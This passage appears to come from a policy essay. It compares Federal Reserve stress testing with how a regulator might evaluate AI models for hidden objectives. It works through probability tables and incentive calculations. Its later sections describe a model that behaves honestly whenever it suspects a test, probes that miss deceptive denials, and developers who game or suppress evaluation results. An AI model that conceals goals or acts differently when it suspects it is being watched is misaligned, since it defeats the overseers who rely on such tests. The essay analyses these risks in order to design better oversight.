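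Every year the Fed invents a severe recession and uses its own models, with data from the banks, to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose. If a bank's capital ratio would fall from 12% to 9%, that three-point drop helps set the extra capital it must hold, called the stress capital buffer. Because the Fed chooses the model, the bank cannot lower the figure by choosing a convenient one.

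The banks complain that they could not see how the models worked. Industry groups sued in December 2024 over what they considered opaque models and volatile results (Hintze, 2026). In a statement in Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they blamed flawed models and secrecy for reducing market liquidity and making credit scarcer and more expensive. The banks have an obvious interest in a milder test, but they were not the only critics. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's own vice chair for supervision, criticised "the absence of any meaningful appeals process" (ABA Banking Journal, 2025).

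The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found other faults in 2016. The Fed told banks to manage the risk of error across their whole system of models, but had not focused on doing so for its own stress-test models. It also had not explicitly analysed how to weigh a severe test's benefits against its effect on the cost and availability of credit. By March 2020, according to GAO's *Federal Reserve Recommendations*, the Fed still had no process for communicating how uncertain its estimates were. A public authority can be just as careless as a bank about its own errors, even though it has less reason to understate risk.

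Publishing the models creates a different problem. In October 2025, the Fed proposed opening them to public comment. Barr voted against the proposal, and in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025) he predicted that banks would game the test and that it would become "an ossified exercise". The consultation did delay changes to the test. The Federal Reserve (2026) mostly reused its 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed the comments, and the Board left the banks' buffers at their old levels. Barr objected to the buffer decision in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026).

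The Board adopted the reforms on 30 September 2026 by six votes to one. It will ask for comments every year and average each bank's results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*. The averaging starts in 2028, and the Fed expects the changes to reduce the yearly volatility of the requirements by about half, according to 鲍, in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. If a bank's results in three successive years are x₁, x₂ and x₃, its averaged result changes by

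(x₂ + x₃)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₃ − x₁)/2

If a bank's results vary independently around a steady level, averaging them over two years typically halves the change from one year to the next. But if the bank really does become riskier, only half of the increase reaches its capital requirement in the first year.

Like the Fed, an AI oversight body would have to choose how much of its testing to keep secret, but with more at stake. A bank that knows the Fed's models can move into assets whose risk those models underestimate, while a developer that has the official probe and test cases can train its model to pass without making it safer. The body could publish its method and old test cases, keep the current ones secret, and let developers appeal by submitting their own measurements. It would also need access to activations and enough skilled staff to build probes for every major model.

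An official probe might still miss a hidden objective. The severe recession in a stress test seldom happens, so the Fed has few chances to compare its forecasts with results, and an oversight body would have even fewer. Two ideas from critics of the Fed's reforms may therefore suit AI better than the stress test. Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025) reports that Barr wanted to separate capital levels from the test results. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official whom 鲍 quotes, would use the test to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. An oversight body could use its own probe to decide what to investigate, without making release depend automatically on the score.

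### A clean probe and a suspicious model

A developer might want to sell a capable new model and also use it in its own research. In this hypothetical case, the developer's probe detected no deception, the behavioural tests found no problems, and the model often identified its situation as a possible test.

The behavioural tests and the probe may both come back clean because the model behaves honestly whenever it suspects a test, which leaves the probe no deception to detect. The regulator should therefore ask where the probe's conversations came from. Conversations from real use would be better evidence. So would answers to direct questions about the model's goals, since a model that conceals a goal has to lie about it even in a test. The probe can still miss such lies, as it did with nearly all of the Bird Labs model's denials to free users.

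Suppose the regulator starts with a 10% suspicion that the model has a hidden objective. A safe model has a 98% chance of passing the behavioural tests, and a model that is hiding something and suspects a test has a 90% chance. Passing lowers the suspicion only to 9.3%. The effect of the probe result then depends on how often the probe would catch such a model, assuming a 2% false-positive rate and no common cause for the two clean results:

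| What the regulator believes about the probe | Remaining suspicion |
|---|---|
| It provides no evidence | 9.3% |
| It catches 60% of such models | 4.0% |
| It catches 95% | 0.5% |
| It probably catches 95%, but there is a 10% chance that it does not work on this kind of model | 1.5% |

A small doubt about whether the probe works at all nearly triples the remaining suspicion. More test conversations of the same kind would not remove that doubt.

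The four positions lead to these decisions:

| Position | Decision | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for firmer science | Ignore the probe. Allow low-risk uses with warnings and require human oversight for the rest | Evidence that the method finds unfamiliar faults in new models |
| Support but never decide | Put the probe result in the safety case. Authorise only uses with all six properties | Adding a missing property, such as monitoring |
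| Recompute narrow claims | Give the result no weight until an outsider has rerun it, then accept only a narrower claim | A successful rerun on new test cases |
| Measure officially | Postpone the decision on risky uses | The body's own results |

None of the four positions treats the developer's result as decisive, and all four would probably keep the model from working unsupervised in the developer's own research for now. In practice, they differ on how a developer can get that restriction lifted. The first position requires the developer to wait for the whole field to improve, while the other three allow the developer to do something about its own model.

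Three of the positions are compatible. A regulator could have outsiders recompute narrow claims this year, refuse to approve a release on a clean result alone, and gradually build the capacity to make its own measurements. Waiting for firmer science is harder to combine with these, because recomputing results on real models is one of the main ways to find out whether the science is firm.

### Whether bad news should count for more

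If the same developer reports that its probe did find deception, the regulator has more reason to believe this than a clean result, because it goes against the developer's interest. A developer might adjust a probe until it stops reporting deception, but would seldom have a reason to make it report more.

An example shows the size of the effect. Say an investigation with a probe raises an alarm for 90% of models with a hidden objective and 5% of models without one. The regulator again starts at 10%:

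| What the developer does | Suspicion after a clean report | Suspicion after an alarming report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports every result | 1.2% | 67% |
| Turns half of its alarming results into clean ones | 5.9% | 67% |

If a developer suppresses true and false alarms at the same rate, a clean report becomes much weaker evidence of safety, but an alarming report remains as strong a sign of danger as before. If the developer mainly hides serious alarms, a larger share of the alarms it reports will be false.

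The argument is also limited because developers sometimes gain from alarming findings, which can make a model look powerful or support rules that would burden their rivals. And it applies to the result of an investigation, not to a single flagged response, because when deception is rare, nearly all flags are false, whoever reports them.

One reply is that giving bad news more weight discourages developers from looking for it, as Leitner and Yilmaz's theory of banks would predict. How serious this is depends on what happens to a developer that does not look. Suppose that restrictions on an unmeasured model cost $30 million and that an alarm raises the cost to $60 million. A clean result that an outsider has recomputed removes the restrictions. With a 10% chance of an alarm, the expected cost of measuring is

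0.10 × $60 million = $6 million

which is much less than $30 million, so the developer measures. But if the regulator gives clean results no weight, the restrictions stay in place after one, and the expected cost becomes

0.90 × $30 million + 0.10 × $60 million = $33 million

and the developer is better off not looking. Clean results therefore have to earn something, or the regulator has to make the measurement compulsory. This counts against ignoring activation-based evidence until the science improves, since the developers who could improve it would have less reason to try.

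The reward for a clean result also gives the developer a reason to hide an alarm. Hiding one would save it $60 million, so if the chance of discovery is one in five, the penalty for hiding must exceed $300 million. A developer that reports an alarm should face only the restrictions that the danger justifies.

These incentives cover only measurements the regulator knows to ask for. If a new method indicates a possible danger, the regulator could promise not to fine the developer for the finding, but it could not credibly promise to allow the release.
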